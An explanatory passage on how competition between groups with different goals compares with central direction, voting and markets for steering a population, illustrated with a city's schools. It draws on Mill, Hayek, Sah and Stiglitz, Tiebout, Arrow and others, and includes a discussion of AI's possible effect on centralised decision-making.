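# Competition between groups with different goals as a way of steering a population

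## Four ways of steering a population, and what is being compared

Competition between groups with different goals is one way of steering a population, or influencing what large numbers of people work towards. Churches, universities, charities, political movements and countries pursue different goals, and some gain members, money and influence while others lose them. Economists, philosophers and game theorists (who study decisions whose results depend on what other people decide) have asked when such competition gives better results than one authority with one goal, and how it differs from voting and markets.

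People disagree about what schools are for, so a city's schools are a useful example. Suppose 70% of families care most about exam results, 20% want their children to learn a trade, and 10% care most about character traits such as perseverance and consideration for others. The city could run its schools in four ways.

### Who sets the goal, and what happens when it fails

Under central direction, one authority sets one goal, or one weighting of several goals, for everybody. In the school example, the city's education department chooses exam results and gives every head teacher a target pass rate. Its officials learn how schools are doing from test scores, inspections and reports from their own staff. The department can spread the cost of buildings and buses over all the schools, and a child whose parents take no interest gets the same schooling as anyone else. But if exam results are the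 wrong goal, every school makes the same mistake at once, and parents have no nearby school with a different goal to compare theirs with. The mistake lasts until officials admit it. Writing about England's switch to comprehensive schools, which take pupils of all abilities, the economist John Kay complained that honest feedback never reached officials.

With elected school boards, the winning side sets the goal. The exam families outnumber the rest, so the trades families and the character families get exam schools too. Each vote counts the same, so elections give little information about how strongly anyone feels, and a voter who likes a candidate's view of trades may have to accept that candidate's view of buses. When a goal fails, the voters can throw out the board, and the new board's goal applies across the whole city.

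If firms sell the places, each family sets its own goal and buys what suits it, within what it can afford. Firms learn from prices and sales, and Friedrich Hayek famously argued for markets on the grounds that prices bring together scattered knowledge. Firms stop offering courses that nobody buys. They mostly share one goal, profit, so a firm that replaces Latin with plumbing has changed its product but not its goal.

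In plural competition, several groups pursue different goals and grow or shrink according to some test of success. In the city, three networks run schools, one aiming at exam results, one at trades and one at character. Unlike the firms, the trades network is run by people who believe in trades and would go on teaching them even if exam places filled faster. Each network measures its own success, and families add information by joining or leaving. A network with a bad goal shrinks or closes while the pupils of the other networks carry on as before. If the city pays the fees, a poor family's choice counts as much as a rich one's. The city will also want common rules that bind all the networks, such as a right to leave and a minimum of reading and arithmetic.

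Real cases can mix these arrangements. A religious school may charge fees, a profit-making firm may have an owner with strong beliefs, and an elected board may license several networks. The economist Charles Tiebout and the philosopher Robert Nozick each described a version in which people move between whole communities. To tell which arrangement a real case most resembles, it helps to ask whether several goals are being pursued at once, and whether any single decision sets how many people live under each.

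### Goals, metrics and what makes a group grow

A network's value system is its goals and how it ranks them. Its metric is how it measures its own success. The success criterion is whatever decides which networks grow and which shrink. For schools this may be pupils or money, and in other settings it may be votes or military strength. Selection, the process by which some groups gain ground and others lose it, depends only on the success criterion, which may not match the network's value system or its metric.

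For example, the character network's goal is for pupils to grow into steady, considerate adults, which nobody can observe for years. Its staff therefore survey the pupils every spring and use the scores as the metric. Its income depends on enrolment, so enrolment is the success criterion. Pupils may learn which answers please their teachers, which raises the scores without changing anyone's character. Enrolment may rise because the network has opened a site in a pleasant suburb. The network may also achieve its goal and still lose pupils, because parents choose a secondary school when the child is eleven and the benefits only show in adulthood.

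The slide from goal to metric is known as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once officials use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. A column in Education Week (2018) gives an example from schools. The No Child Left Behind Act, an American law, required states to track violence in schools to identify the dangerous ones. In hundreds of districts, the number of reported incidents then fell almost to zero, because many schools had stopped reporting them. The columnist had the same worry about plans to score schools on traits such as persistence.

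That worry applies to the character network, because its metric can be a good one. In *School Effects on Socioemotional Development, School-Based Arrests, and Educational Attainment*, Jackson, Porter and colleagues (2020) measured pupils' social and emotional development from their own survey answers. High schools that improved it in ninth grade (at about fourteen) had fewer arrests at school, and more of their pupils finished school and went on to college, even after the researchers allowed for the schools' effects on test scores. Such a survey can be informative when little depends on the answers, but if the city closed the lowest-scoring schools, teachers would have a strong reason to coach pupils in what to write.

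A metric can also miss a goal that a school is achieving. Career Academies, in the United States, are small schools inside ordinary high schools, each built around one occupation or industry, with employers who help to design the curriculum and provide work experience. CLEAR's *Career Academies*, a US Department of Labor summary, describes a randomised trial of them in nine high schools. According to MDRC's *Career Academies*, the evaluators' own account, the trial followed more than 1,400 young people for eight years after their scheduled graduation date. Those in the academy group earned on average $2,088 a year more than the others, or 11 percent, with the gains mostly among young men. Yet the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2017), reviewing the same trial, listed no effect on standardised test scores or on later qualifications. Nearly everyone in both groups finished high school, which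 left little room to improve graduation rates. An education department that used exam results as its only metric would have seen no benefit from the academies.

The success criterion can reward the wrong thing even when families choose freely. In *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?*, Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues (2017) used the ranked lists that applicants to New York City's high schools submit. Parents preferred schools with high-achieving pupils, and those schools improved their pupils' results more. But after accounting for the quality of the other pupils, the researchers found no relation between a school's effectiveness and how much parents wanted it. A school network that depends on enrolment could therefore grow by recruiting strong pupils, without teaching any better. This is a serious problem for plural competition, whose promise depends on how closely the success criterion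 follows what people care about.

### Variety, selection and copying

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic statement of the idea that rival ways of living are a source of progress. Mill argued that because people are fallible, there should be "experiments of living" as well as different opinions, and that the worth of each way of life should be "proved practically" by people who choose to try it. He set one limit, that nobody's experiment may injure others. In the school example, this is the worry about spillovers, the effects of one group's conduct on people outside it.

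Mill's argument has three steps. The variety step requires somebody to try something different. Mill thought that only a few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others adopted them. Variety therefore means that some children in the city will spend years in a network founded on a poor idea.

Selection comes next, as some attempts spread and others decline. Mill wanted the widest scope for unusual conduct so that people could judge from experience, over time, which parts of it deserved to become customs. Selection can also happen without anyone judging the attempts, as when a network of schools goes bankrupt because its landlord raises the rent.

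In the copying step, others adopt what worked. *On Liberty* gives the state a role here, as a "central depository, and active circulator and diffuser" of what people have learned from many trials. People can copy methods without copying goals. For example, the exam network might borrow the character network's way of handling bullying and still focus on exams. But if every network copies the goal of the most popular one, the city loses the variety it started with and is back to a single goal.

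Mill's plan for schools is close to the fourth arrangement in the city. The state would require every child to reach a certain standard, let parents choose where and how, help poor families with the fees, and check the results by public examinations. State-run schools would exist, if at all, as "one among many competing experiments". He wanted the examinations to keep to facts and positive science, so that governments could not use them to shape opinion. Goodhart's law suggests a second danger, which he did not discuss, that schools whose survival depends on a common examination will drift towards a common goal.

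Mill also judged, without offering a test, that Europe owed its progress wholly to its "plurality of paths." He argued that its classes and nations had gone different ways and each had wanted to force the others onto its own path, but none had succeeded for long, and each had in time accepted what was good in the others. He contrasted this with China, which he believed had stood still for thousands of years.

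Social experiments predate 1859. Some forty years earlier, the cotton manufacturer Robert Owen described his mill village of New Lanark as an experiment (Schliesser 2024, *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*). Owen housed and schooled his workers, drilled them in his principles, and made a great deal of money. He declared the principles universal and proposed that the government apply them to the whole nation, but he did not publish the data that would have let anyone check. His scheme combined an experiment with copying by decree, but it had no selection, because no rival village was testing other principles alongside his.

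Among present-day philosophers, Muldoon (2015), in *Expanding the Justificatory Framework of Mill's Experiments in Living*, has taken the idea furthest from the individual. He argues that a political culture is justified by people's ability to reject the consensus and try something else, whereas many philosophers would look for reasons that everyone shares. Syndicate's discussion of his later book, *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, notes his optimism that fruitful ways of living will spread beyond the communities that tried them. This prediction about copying could be false even if he is right about justification.

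### Three meanings of "better"

Whether plural competition beats the alternatives depends on what counts as better, and people who argue about it often have different standards in mind.

The simplest standard is whether people get what they already want. Mill remarked that a man cannot get a coat or boots that fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that fitting him with a life is no easier. If every school is an exam school, 70 of every 100 families get what they want. With three networks, all 100 do, because of sorting, which means that people move to the group whose goals or rules suit them best. But if a network needs 15 of every 100 families to cover its costs, the character network closes and the figure drops to 90.

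Another possible standard is whether people discover better goals. Parents who never considered a trade might want one for their child after hearing what the academy graduates earned. A city where every family already has the school it asked for would score perfectly on the first standard, but its families might never make this discovery, because nobody there has a reason to try anything new. The difficulty with this standard is deciding who ranks the goals. *Building better agents*, a paper that proposes a "science of value competition", takes the utilitarian view that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being, and treats competing values as means to social welfare. This leaves one master goal in place, and readers who reject that goal will not be persuaded.

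The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson found a less demanding answer in Mill's own life, as Schliesser recounts. Mill's father had brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian principles, but when Mill went through a mental crisis, Bentham's theories offered him no remedy. On Anderson's reading, a conception of the good passes the test if a person who lives by it can use it to understand both the crisis and the recovery. People can then learn from experience that a goal was mistaken, without an outside judge. But the test is personal, so it gives a city council little help in comparing two networks that both have contented graduates.

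The last standard is whether the population survives and grows. Suppose the exam network sends its best pupils to universities elsewhere and few return, while the trades graduates stay, open businesses and pay taxes. Families may like the exam network best, but the city would grow faster without it. A network could also do well by this standard by making it hard for pupils to leave, even if they neither got what they wanted nor found anything better.

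### What different kinds of evidence can show

In a formal model, the modeller writes down who wants what and what makes a group grow, then works out the consequences. Such a model can prove that competition between groups with different goals beats central direction under stated conditions, but it cannot show how often those conditions hold. Some models also leave out differences in goals. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that in earlier models of research communities, scientists with the same evidence agree on the value of every approach, so these models deal only with different methods for reaching one goal. Computer simulations let researchers follow many unlike individuals over many rounds, but the results may depend on rules the programmer happened to choose.

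Laboratory experimenters put people into groups with different rules, pay them according to how well they do, and often let them switch groups. Because the experimenter controls the rules, the results are good evidence about causes and about whether people sort themselves as the first standard assumes. However, the groups last only an hour or two, and participants have no lifelong attachment to them.

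Field studies of hospitals, schools and research funders have real stakes, and some, like the academies trial, also have random assignment. But researchers usually score every organisation by the same outcome, such as test scores or deaths, whatever its own goal may be. Competition between governments involves more of life, since people and firms that move take on a whole package of taxes, services and laws, so it is hard to tell which part of the package they moved for. Religious and political history covers the rise and fall of value systems over centuries, so it is the most useful source on survival and growth. However, its cases are few and hard to separate from one another, and the groups that died out often left little record of their goals.

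## Models in which several goals do better than one

### Five groups and one good goal

Suppose any goal a group might adopt has a 30% chance of being good, and nobody can tell beforehand which goals are good. An authority that picks one goal for the whole population succeeds 30% of the time. If five groups each pick a goal independently, the chance that all five pick badly is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one picks a good goal is about 83%.

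Having several groups does not automatically benefit the population. If people stay in the groups where they started, an average of 30% live under a good goal, the same as under the single authority. The groups only spread the risk. Under the authority, everybody has a bad goal 70% of the time. With five groups, that happens only 17% of the time, but everybody has a good goal only about once in 400 tries. A cautious population might still prefer the five groups because they make it less likely that everybody ends up with a bad goal.

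To gain on average, people have to recognise the good goal and then copy it or join the group that holds it. If they can always do so, they end up with a good goal 83% of the time. If they instead rely on a test that good goals pass 80% of the time and bad goals 30% of the time, and everybody then adopts one of the goals that passed (or a random one if none did), the figure drops to about 51%. If selection rewards the wrong trait, so that bad goals pass 80% of the time and good ones 30%, it drops to 14%, which is worse than letting the authority pick blindly.

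The groups' choices also have to be independent. If there is an even chance that all five founders took their goals from the same thinker, and so are all right or all wrong together, the 83% falls to 57%.

An authority could also try several goals, one after another. If it admits each failure and starts again, five attempts give it the same 83% chance of finding a good goal. But if each attempt takes ten years, the search could last 50 years, and officials would have to judge each goal without seeing another in use at the same time. Competition between groups with different goals is faster and allows comparison. Its advantage is greater if real authorities are slow to admit failure.

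### Knowledge that a centre lacks

In the example, the authority and the groups all pick equally well. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives a reason to expect the authority to do worse. Hayek argued that much useful knowledge is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to a central board, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality, so the person on the spot has to make the decision. That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and can learn it from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

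Most of Hayek's examples concern means, and a city could accept his argument by letting head teachers choose their own methods while setting them all the same exam target. But he also wrote that only individuals know the relative importance of their own ends. The head of a school near the harbour may know that the boatyards cannot find welders and that several families would be proud to have a welder in the family. The education department's survey may record those families only as "moderately interested in vocational options". Hayek accepted that a well-chosen group of experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, so the case for central direction looks stronger where the merit of a goal is mostly a scientific question, as with wiping out a disease.

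Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI could weaken Hayek's case for decentralised decisions by turning local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere, and by increasing the amount of information one decision-maker can handle. Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, as in a café chain. Central ownership lets headquarters coordinate the cafés. Local ownership gives the managers more reason to learn about their neighbourhoods, because each keeps a working café if the relationship with headquarters breaks down. As long as only the manager can hold the local knowledge, local ownership produces more, as Hayek would expect.

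Once the knowledge can move, the result depends on four quantities. There are N local units, of which headquarters can process K. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ. A manager working alone can realise a share α of the value that the same effort would have in partnership with headquarters. Central ownership is then certain to produce more if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

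In an example with 21 schools whose heads could each realise 20% alone, suppose headquarters can process only seven of the schools. Central ownership is then sure to win only if coordination multiplies the value of effort by about 3.7. If headquarters can process all 21, a multiple of 1.22 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take their evidence mainly from American shops. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Managers at Walmart's headquarters began deciding what each store would stock. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This rise fits the theory, although retailers can also grow for reasons unrelated to information, such as bargaining power over suppliers.

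In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the chapter, Goldfarb points out that knowledge can also move from the centre to local units. In a franchise, headquarters staff often have the hard-to-teach skills, in marketing and supply chains, while the local work follows a manual. A restaurant owner with a capable AI system might forecast demand as well as the chain does and not need to join it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility, but expect coordination to favour the centre wherever the units depend heavily on one another.

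In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, all the parties produce one surplus and share it, so nobody disagrees about what the cafés are for. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, a centre could learn to run a trades school as well as the head near the harbour does, but their model does not cover whether the city should have trades schools. They come closest to that question when they list people's more idiosyncratic preferences among the things that machines may never learn perfectly.

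In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek made a different argument, which better data collection does not answer. He said that competition makes sense only where nobody knows the result in advance, since it would be absurd to hold a race if everyone knew who would win. Competition is useful because it produces facts that nobody has yet. A computer can gather what every head teacher in the city knows, but it cannot gather the results of a kind of school that nobody has opened. It might predict those results, and the argument will weaken as such predictions improve. Hayek conceded that the discovery procedure is costly, and that a computer holding all the knowledge anyone had or could acquire would do better than the market.

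Hayek also contrasted an organisation, whose members all serve one ranking of goals, with a market, which serves the different goals of everyone in it. He argued that progress comes when a few people try something new and competition forces the rest to imitate them, and that a majority with the power to forbid the experiment would prevent the discovery. However, people whose income depends on imitating the winners may copy their goals as well as their methods.

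Hayek concluded that where competition is useful, nobody can measure how much of what there was to discover it found, because nobody knows what there was to discover. People can only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not, as they have done with East and West Germany. Hayek thought the history of civilisation was strong evidence for competition.

John Kay calls what makes such a society work "disciplined pluralism". He described it in a lecture, *The Future of Capitalism*, and in an article he adapted from the lecture, *Two cheers for the market* (Prospect, 2013). Pluralism is the freedom to try new products and ways of organising, and discipline is a fairly rigorous process for ending the attempts that fail. In the five-group example, pluralism supplies the five attempts, and discipline moves people out of the bad ones.

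Kay also explained why an authority that could run its own experiments usually runs too few. Committees find reasons why a new proposal will fail, and they are mostly right, because most experiments fail. With the numbers above, a committee that turned down every new goal would be right 70% of the time but would never find a good one. Kay remarked that a planner in the 1970s would not have asked Bill Gates about the future of computing. Examples like this are persuasive partly because we know who succeeded. They leave out the harm done by failed attempts, which in a school falls on the pupils.

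Competition disciplines firms because those that do badly run out of money. This discipline can be much weaker for groups with different goals. For example, a rich donor can keep a failing school open for decades, and parents may be slow to move a child who has friends there.

### Who may say yes and who may say no

A city that doubts its committees could let anyone open a school, or let any one of several bodies give permission. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, worked out when this is wise. They assume that all judges sometimes make mistakes, and they compare two ways of arranging them. In what they call a polyarchy, two people decide independently, and a proposal that one rejects can go to the other. In a hierarchy, both must approve a proposal.

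Let p be the chance that one judge approves a given proposal. With independent judges, the first approves it with probability p. If she does not, which happens with probability 1 − p, the second considers it and approves it with probability p. The total chance of approval is p + (1 − p)p, or p(2 − p). In the chain both must approve, so the chance is p².

Suppose each judge approves 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. The last line of the table shows a mixed arrangement of two separate chains of two judges each, where approval by either chain is enough.

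| Arrangement | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 30% |
| Two independent judges | 96% | 51% |
| A chain of two | 64% | 9% |
| Two independent chains of two | 87% | 17% |

The independent judges approve 32 more of every 100 good proposals than the chain does, and 42 more of every 100 bad ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, independence is therefore better only when a bad project loses less than 32/42, or about 0.76, of what a good one gains. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the two arrangements differ only over proposals that split the judges, so the choice depends on whether such a proposal is, on average, worth accepting.

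The threshold depends on the quality of the proposals and of the judges. If only 30% of proposals are good, as in the five-group example, independence does better only when a bad project loses less than about a third of what a good one gains. If good and bad proposals are equally common, and stricter judges approve 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, independence does better until a bad project loses 1.5 times what a good one gains. In an earlier and fuller version, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) judged the conditions that favour independence to be the more plausible ones.

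That judgement does not hold when failure is ruinous. Suppose a bad project loses ten times what a good one gains, and the city receives 50 good and 50 bad proposals. Measured in gains from one good project, independent judges produce a net loss of 207, a chain of two loses 13, and a chain of three gains 12. Adding more independent judges would make the result worse, since ten of them would let through 97% of the bad proposals. The case for a veto, and for several vetoes in a row, grows stronger as the possible disaster gets larger.

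The mixture in the table does better than a single judge on both counts but requires more reviews. Sah and Stiglitz compare it loosely to a market economy, in which many firms each have their own layers of management. They show that with enough layers of the mixture, screening would become perfect, and that only the cost of the reviews prevents this. A city could divide the decisions differently, applying common rules and a veto to anything that might burn down a building and letting the networks decide the timetable.

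Sah and Stiglitz assume that the judges report only a yes or a no, and in their basic comparison the judges are equally able and make mistakes independently. They also assume that all the judges agree on what makes a project good, which is a problem when applying the result to groups with different goals. The exam network and the character network might disagree about a school with no exams before sixteen even if both knew exactly how it would turn out. The calculation requires gains and losses to be on one scale, and people with different goals may not share one. They are more likely to agree about deaths, fires and bankruptcies, so the argument for a veto over ruinous projects carries over better than the argument for independence on other projects.

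Sah and Stiglitz suspect that independence looks better once bankruptcy can remove bad deciders, but they note that hierarchy may look better where there are spillovers between organisations.

An old objection to all such comparisons is that a central authority can always choose to delegate, so it should be able to do anything that independent deciders can do, and more. Sah and Stiglitz reply that an authority with the right to intervene also has a duty to intervene when things go wrong, and must collect the information to do so. Only a firm commitment not to intervene would make it equivalent to independent deciders. For example, an education department that licensed a character school as an experiment would come under pressure to intervene after the school's first bad exam results, and the experiment might end before anyone learned much from it.

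### Opposed advocates

Rival goals can also help an authority that makes a single decision for everyone. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) models a decision-maker who needs to pay other people to find evidence on two sides of a question.

Suppose a city council can build a workshop for the trades, build an exam library, or do nothing. It should build one of them if there is a strong case for that one only, and do nothing if there is a strong case for both or for neither. The council hires researchers to look for strong cases, and can base their pay only on its final decision. Each search takes $1,200 worth of a researcher's time and has a 40% chance of turning up a strong case.

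First, the council hires one neutral researcher and promises her a bonus if it builds something. If she investigates one side, she gets the bonus 40% of the time. If she investigates both, she gets it 48% of the time, because the council builds nothing when she finds strong cases for both sides. The second search raises her chances by only eight percentage points, so the bonus has to be $15,000 to make that search worthwhile, and the council pays $7,200 on average. If a search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus of this kind would persuade her to do the second one.

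Now the council hires two advocates and pays each only if her own side wins. Each wins 24% of the time, when she finds a strong case and her opponent does not. A $5,000 bonus is enough to make each advocate search. The council can expect to pay $2,400 in total, which just covers the cost of the two searches and is a third of the earlier price for the same evidence.

The neutral researcher also has a reason to hide evidence. If she finds a strong case for each side, she earns her bonus only by hiding one of them. Advocates have reason to hide what hurts their side too, but each has an opponent with a strong reason to look for it.

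The result depends on several conditions. The decision-maker can reward people for the decision but not for the evidence, and cannot fine them when they find nothing. Researchers can conceal evidence but cannot forge it. The decision-maker is neutral and can weigh both sides. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, relaxes the first condition by letting the contract depend on the information provided as well as the decision. In its model, partisans still cost less to hire than impartial agents, especially when they work as advocates.

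Courts and legislatures may roughly meet these conditions. Three school networks competing for pupils fit them less well, because no neutral judge hears the evidence and then decides for every family at once. The advocates in the model also don't need to believe in their side, since they work for the bonus. An advocate who does care about her side would need a smaller bonus. If she valued a win at $2,000, a bonus of $3,000 would be enough.

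### Workers who share the goal

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak model organisations with a mission, such as schools, charities and public agencies, whose staff often believe in that mission. They argue that matching workers to missions they believe in makes organisations more efficient and reduces the need for strong financial incentives.

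In a simplified version of their model, a pupil's success is worth 80 points to the school. The school cannot observe the teacher's effort, so it pays her a bonus when the pupil succeeds. The teacher also gets some satisfaction from the success, and each extra bit of effort tires her more than the last. In suitable units, the level of effort that is best for her gives the pupil a percentage chance of success equal to the bonus plus her satisfaction. The school's best bonus is then half the difference between what success is worth to the school and the satisfaction it gives the teacher.

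A teacher who believes in the school's mission might get 40 points of satisfaction. With a bonus of 20, her pupil succeeds 60% of the time. A teacher who thinks the school has the wrong priorities might get 10 points. The school has to offer her a bonus of 35, and her pupil still succeeds only 45% of the time. After the bonus, the first teacher is worth an average of 36 points to the school, and the second about 20.

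Central direction with a single goal therefore has a disadvantage that does not depend on what parents want. If 70% of the city's teachers believe in exams and the city runs only exam schools, the other 30% work in schools whose mission they care little about. With three networks, every teacher could work for a goal she believes in, and the networks would get more effort while paying less in bonuses.

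This works only if workers care about different missions, know each organisation's mission, and can move between organisations. Teachers in a small town with one school cannot sort themselves. The model also takes the worth of the mission as given, and committed teachers will work just as hard for a mistaken goal as for a good one.

Besley and Ghatak note another drawback of matching: it can entrench conservatism and resistance to innovation. A head teacher who changes the mission loses the extra effort of everyone who joined for the old one. In plural competition, this helps the groups stay different, but it also makes them slower to copy a better goal when one appears. New groups, whose staff chose the better goal, may have to do much of the spreading.

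*Building better agents* applies a similar idea to whole societies in its proposed "science of value competition". It treats competition between values as a way to align politicians, managers, professionals and private individuals with social welfare, and to make it cheaper to get socially valuable work out of them. According to the paper, modern societies have fostered four such contests since the late eighteenth century: Bentham's utility against Kant's rights, the centre-left against the centre-right, a school of management that relies on calculation against one that relies on culture and human relations, and people's own self-realisation against the good of the whole.

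This is more a research programme than a worked-out model, and its historical claim is hard to test, because societies that fostered these contests also industrialised and became richer. The paper itself raises two difficulties. Alignment is especially hard to achieve when somebody holds coercive authority, and a science of this kind might lead to nihilism and demoralisation. The second would undermine the proposal. A teacher who came to see her belief in the trades as a device for getting her to work hard for little reward might lose that belief, and would then need more reward to make the same effort.

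### One bad ruler

Besides making honest errors, a centre may come under the control of somebody who means harm. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in December 2025 for keeping power spread among many centres to guard against this.

Suppose each ruler independently has a 10% chance of being bad. With one ruler, there is a 10% chance that everybody lives under a bad one. With five rulers in separate territories, that chance falls to one in 100,000. On average, 10% of people live under a bad ruler in both cases, but with five territories, those under a bad ruler may have somewhere to go and neighbours who can help them.

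Sah and Stiglitz reached a similar result about how leaders choose their successors. In their polyarchy, each of two leaders picks his own successor, while in a hierarchy the person at the top picks both his own and his subordinate's. If a competent leader picks a competent successor 80% of the time and an incompetent one does so 30% of the time, then in the long run 60% of leaders are competent under both systems. But both leaders are incompetent 22% of the time in the hierarchy, against 16% in the polyarchy, and both are competent 42% of the time, against 36%. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that if average output is the same, any society that dislikes risk should prefer the polyarchy.

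Kay argues that ambitious people will try to capture the income that comes with any concentration of power, so dividing the power leaves less to capture. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to favour central control on grounds of efficiency, but they worry about the political effects, because large firms can spend more on lobbying, and those that run search engines and AI systems also influence what the public reads.

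The argument for many centres depends heavily on how much harm a bad ruler can do outside his own territory. With one ruler there is a 10% chance that he is bad, and with five there is a 41% chance that at least one of them is. If his neighbours can contain him, most people are safer than they would be under a single ruler. If he can conquer them, or release something that kills their citizens too, then having five rulers raises the risk to everyone from 10% to as much as 41%. Weapons, borders and alliances therefore matter as much to this argument as the number of centres.

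Common rules against force would help, but somebody has to enforce them, and the enforcer could also turn out to be bad. A narrow power, such as a veto over attacks on neighbours, is safer to hand over than the power to set goals, because a bad enforcer can do less with it. The power has to stay narrow, because an enforcer who may forbid anything can forbid every goal except one.

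## How rivalry between groups compares with voting and with markets

### Whose wishes count

Elections, markets and competition between groups all let ordinary people influence what a population works towards, but they weigh people differently. Suppose 60 of 100 people want policy A, 40 want policy B, and each gains 1 unit from living under the policy they prefer. Each person has one vote in an election, so A wins and the total gain is 60.

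Now suppose B's supporters care more, and each would gain 3. The election still produces A and a gain of 60, although B would have produced 120, because each vote counts the same however much the voter cares. If the two sides could bid for the policy and everybody had the same income, B's supporters would win. But if A's supporters were ten times as rich, they could outbid people who cared three times as much, because bids depend on wealth as well as strength of feeling.

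When groups with different goals compete, a person's influence depends on what the groups need from them. A church that runs on volunteers has to please people with free evenings, and a campaign that runs on donations has to please donors. Where groups compete by force, people who can fight have the most influence. Influence also depends on who might leave. A school network that wants pupils has little reason to please a family with no car and no other school within walking distance, because it will keep that family anyway.

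A city that pays the fees can change these weights. If it pays double for children from poor families, for example, the networks have a reason to compete for those children.

### One ranking or several

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into one collective ranking can meet four conditions for every set of rankings people might have. The collective ranking must be consistent, so that if exams rank above trades and trades above character, exams rank above character. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must put it higher too. The order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person's ranking may always prevail.

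Majority voting can give inconsistent results. Suppose 35 of every 100 families in the city rank exams first, then trades, then character. Another 33 put trades first, then character, then exams, and the other 32 put character first, then exams, then trades. Exams beat trades by 67 to 33, trades beat character by 68 to 32, and character beats exams by 65 to 35, so no goal beats both of the others. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore chooses the goal. If the city votes on exams against trades and then puts the winner up against character, it gets character schools, but if it starts with trades against character, it gets exam schools.

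With three networks, the city does not have to rank the goals, and every family gets its first choice. Markets avoid the problem in the same way, since people can buy different coats without agreeing on which is best. But some decisions can't be separated. The city has only one river, so all the networks need a single policy on what goes into it. Disagreements can also return within a network, for example when the exam families disagree about music, sport and languages.

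In the example of 100 people, two separate communities produce a gain of 100, against 60 from a single vote. If B's community harms each A resident by an amount s, through noise or pollution for instance, the total falls to 100 − 60s, which is below 60 once s is more than two-thirds. The A residents lose at any s above zero, so they might vote against separation even when it would raise the total. At s = ½ the harm comes to 30, and B's supporters, who gain 40 between them, could compensate the A residents in full and still be better off. If running a second community costs 40 or more, the gain from separating disappears even when s is zero.

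### Moving house as a way of choosing

Economists in the 1950s, especially Paul Samuelson, thought that no market could determine how much to spend on public goods such as street lighting, which many people enjoy at once. If people's taxes depend on how much lighting they say they want, they have a reason to say they want very little and then enjoy what their neighbours pay for.

Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that this need not be true of local services, because people show what they want by where they live. Parents may choose a suburb that spends heavily on schools, and golfers may choose one with a municipal course. He compared moving house to a shopping trip. His model rests on seven assumptions:

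1. People can move freely, and they go to the community that best suits their preferences, which do not change.
2. They know how communities differ in taxes and services.
3. They have many communities to choose from.
4. Jobs do not tie anyone to a place. Everyone might be living on dividends.
5. No community's services help or harm another community.
6. Each mix of services has a best population, at which the cost per resident is lowest, because something such as land is fixed.
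7. Communities below that size try to attract residents, and communities above it try to lose them.

Tiebout illustrated his sixth assumption with a town where 13,000 residents would want 500 yards of beach. If the town has 600 yards, its population cannot double because there would not be enough beach. Anyone who arrives too late has to take the next best place, and how much this matters depends on how many similar towns there are.

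Local governments in Tiebout's model keep their taxes and services fixed, and the ones that suit enough people fill up. Tiebout described them as "adopted by" the economic system, as opposed to adapting to what residents want. This is selection between groups, and it counts as plural competition if the communities have different goals. But people's preferences are fixed as well, so the model only covers whether people get what they already want, not whether they might move to a town and discover a better way to live.

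Tiebout acknowledged that moving costs undermine his result. If lifeguards win a pay rise, taxes go up in seaside towns, and residents who do not care about the beach must decide whether the tax saving is worth a move. A family that could save $300 a year will not spend $15,000 on moving, so a council can stay slightly out of line with what residents want for decades without losing any of them.

### When separate choices beat a uniform one

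The economist Wallace Oates gave an argument for local decisions that does not depend on people moving. In his decentralisation theorem (1972), if central provision saves no money and there are no spillovers, letting each place have the amount of a service that suits it is at least as good as giving every place the same amount. Koethenbuerger points out in *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) that the argument implicitly assumes the centre must treat every place alike. A centre that knew what each place wanted, and was free to provide it, could match anything the local governments did.

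Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, gave two reasons why real central governments fall short of this. They have trouble finding out what people in each place want, as Hayek argued, and they face political pressure to treat everyone equally. A central government free to treat places differently may also abuse that freedom. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, describe a model by Besley and Coate in which a representative picked at random sets public spending in two regions. If spending in one region doesn't affect the other, she spends nothing on the region she doesn't represent.

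With spillovers, the choice depends on how much the places differ. In Koethenbuerger's model, region i spends gᵢ, and also benefits from a share α of what region j spends, so it enjoys

Gᵢ = gᵢ + αgⱼ.

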